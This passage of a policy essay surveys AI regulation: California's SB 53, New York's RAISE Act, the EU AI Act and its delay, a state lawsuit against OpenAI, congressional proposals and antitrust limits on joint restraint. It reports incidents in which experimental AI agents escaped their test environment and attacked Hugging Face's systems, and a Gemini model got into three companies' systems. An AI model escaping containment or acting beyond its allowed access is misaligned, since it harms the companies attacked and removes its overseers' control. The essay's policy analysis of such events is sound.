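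New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and violations will carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The agreed version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Protection for whistle-blowers

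SB 53 also protects some employees who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and share the reports with directors every quarter.

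If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. This helps employees, who rarely have access to the records of why a manager dismissed them.

But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably wouldn't have qualified. David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety reports, probably would have, but the law protects reports to officials and managers, not public essays. Other California law protects a wider range of employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections.

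### Less urgency about discrimination

SB 53 doesn't cover discrimination. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected a million women, that wouldn't qualify as a catastrophe under the law, because it would cause no deaths or property damage.

The EU's Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, along with systems that score exams or decide who can get a loan. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the rules are needed because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so they struggle to tell whether it treated them unfairly, and existing law isn't enough. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.

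Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, that law came into force on July 27, less than a week before the original deadline. Rules for standalone systems, including hiring tools, will now apply from December 2, 2027, and rules for AI inside other regulated products from August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to set out how companies can comply.

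The same law could help fairness work. To test whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this testing.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only delayed the requirements instead of fixing this problem. If Raposo is right, the delay may lead to weaker rules later rather than the same rules with better standards.

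Colorado's law on AI discrimination has had similar trouble. Passed in 2024, it required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators then delayed its start from February to the end of June 2026, while the governor pressed for a narrower law.

New AI laws therefore favour catastrophic risk for now, at least in their timing. In the EU, the Commission could act on systemic risks 16 months before the rules for hiring tools apply. But employers who use AI still have to obey ordinary discrimination law, and the EU has banned some practices, including social scoring, since February 2025. Before the new laws, no comparable rules required developers to assess whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. The postponed rules are also stricter in some ways than SB 53, which mostly holds developers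 to standards they write themselves.

Ordinary discrimination law often relies on the victim to discover the problem. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, which isn't enough to reveal a bias that shows up only across thousands. The high-risk rules would require developers to look for bias first, which is the fairness work that companies have cut.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. A public nuisance is something that endangers or interferes with the public, such as a factory that pollutes a river.

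The complaint accuses OpenAI of crowding out safety work, blaming the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to Bonta, OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested the models in a flawed environment and missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily summarised or redacted material.

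OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs have had similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test. Such incidents make OpenAI less unusual, but they are a weak defence if the whole industry is careless.

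The remedies could matter far more than a fine under SB 53. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An order about testing could cover the period before a release, when the accident happened. Making OpenAI give up profits would also reduce the incentive to test hastily, though a court would struggle to work out how much of its income came from doing so.

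At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida filed the first suit, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Sam Altman of suppressing internal safety warnings. These cases rely on existing laws against deception, so states can sue without waiting for an AI law.

However, fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer can show the document to a jury. An engineer who emails her manager about a flaw may help the company fix it, but she also creates evidence that the company knew. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document their risks and let courts compare each developer's records with its peers',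 so that companies would no longer gain from ignorance.

### Does the EU's law cover a test that escapes?

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents by July 31, two days before its enforcement powers began. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first round of requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

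Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a serious legal argument. Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before their developers put them on the market or into service. OpenAI was testing the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face.

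The Act might still apply. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's servers arguably counts as that, though OpenAI didn't intend to test its models there. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Apollo Research distinguishes experiments that come before any deployment, which fall outside the Act, from internal deployment, which may fall within it. A company that has thousands of agents doing its research every day is deploying them internally, but a hacking test looks more like an experiment before deployment.

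Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, called the Commission's case-by-case approach "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the law would need an update if the exemption covered escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk's approach is the more sensible policy, but a court has to apply the Act as written.

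If the exemption applies, any developer, not just these two companies, could comply fully with the Act's rules for released models while doing its most dangerous work in tests the Act doesn't cover.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, have the government evaluate models and let it block dangerous ones. States could keep their own stronger laws.

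| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Contains no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, developers would be liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

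Approval before release would protect best against a rushed launch. It wouldn't by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the flawed test environment, and the liability rule would have given Hugging Face a clear claim for its losses.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that Transformer describes as limiting the pace of capabilities, so it comes closest to regulating scaling. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in Gan's scenario a developer's computing power grows eightfold in that time.

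### Antitrust law and joint restraint

Developers could slow down together without waiting for Congress, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might be illegal. American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, because companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on price competition before the US Supreme Court by arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to slow AI because racing is dangerous seems uncomfortably close to that argument. A narrower agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend, since companies could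 still compete on everything else.

In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim has an obvious weakness, because rivals can say similar things in public without having agreed to anything. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety staff from talking to their counterparts at other companies.

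Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help cautious companies, but it wouldn't stop private citizens from suing.

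A legal minimum avoids most of this problem. Companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another, and they are generally free to lobby for the law together. Developers that want a slower race therefore have good reason to prefer legislation to a pact, even if the pact would be quicker.

### Paperwork, small companies and China

One objection to regulation is that compliance work could replace the research that regulation is supposed to encourage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that this could happen because a regulator can check whether a report exists much more easily than whether a model is safe, which gives companies a reason to move safety staff from experiments to reports. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are a fairly light burden, and that large developers had already committed to some of the most demanding ones. SB 53 also lets a company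 put the required information in a system card it would have published anyway. That answers the complaint that the rules are burdensome, but it also means that the law may produce little work that wasn't happening already.

Another worry is that large companies can afford lawyers and small ones can't. This is a stronger objection to the EU's high-risk rules, which can apply to a small company that makes one hiring tool, than to laws for frontier models. Under SB 53, a company has no duties as a frontier developer if it has never trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's revenue threshold may even be too high, since a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would escape most of the duties.

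The objection about China is harder to answer because a state or federal law can't bind every rival. The race model gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the law requires precautions of 0.8 from one of the two teams and the other does as it likes:

| | No law | Law binds one team | Law binds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions of the first team | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precautions of the second team | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
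| First team's chance of winning | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| First team's chance of winning safely | 25% | 31% | 40% |
| Risk of disaster | 50% | 27% | 20% |

The regulated team loses ground, but its chance of winning without a disaster rises. That leaves it better off, even though it regards its rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Its rival also takes more care, because it can keep up while cutting fewer corners. A real rival might not respond this way, and the result would be worse for the regulated team if the law slowed it down without making its AI safer. Still, the model shows that losing some ground isn't a sufficient argument against a rule.

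Rival companies in China are regulated too. According to a February 2025 survey of national rules by Casper and colleagues, China required companies to register models and label AI-generated content, while the United States had at most proposed registration. The EU's AI Act also applies to any company that puts AI on the European market, wherever it is based.

### Have companies changed what they do?

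The clearest change so far is in companies' documentation. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in response to Californian and European law. xAI released its first extensively documented Grok model in August, the month the Commission's powers began. The timing suggests that those powers may have prompted the documentation, but xAI had also been subject to California's law since January.

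Companies that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than others on the 2025 transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. The Code is unlikely to explain much of this difference, because the index scored models that were already out in May 2025, before the Code existed, and companies comfortable with disclosure are probably more willing to sign.

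Access for European officials is a more substantial change. The EU's cybersecurity agency is now testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the agency to have access to such models, and in August the Commission said it would seek access if necessary. The arrangement is voluntary, and the Commission hasn't said whether the pressure led to it. A company that expects a legal demand may well prefer to volunteer, so the law could change its behaviour without being enforced.
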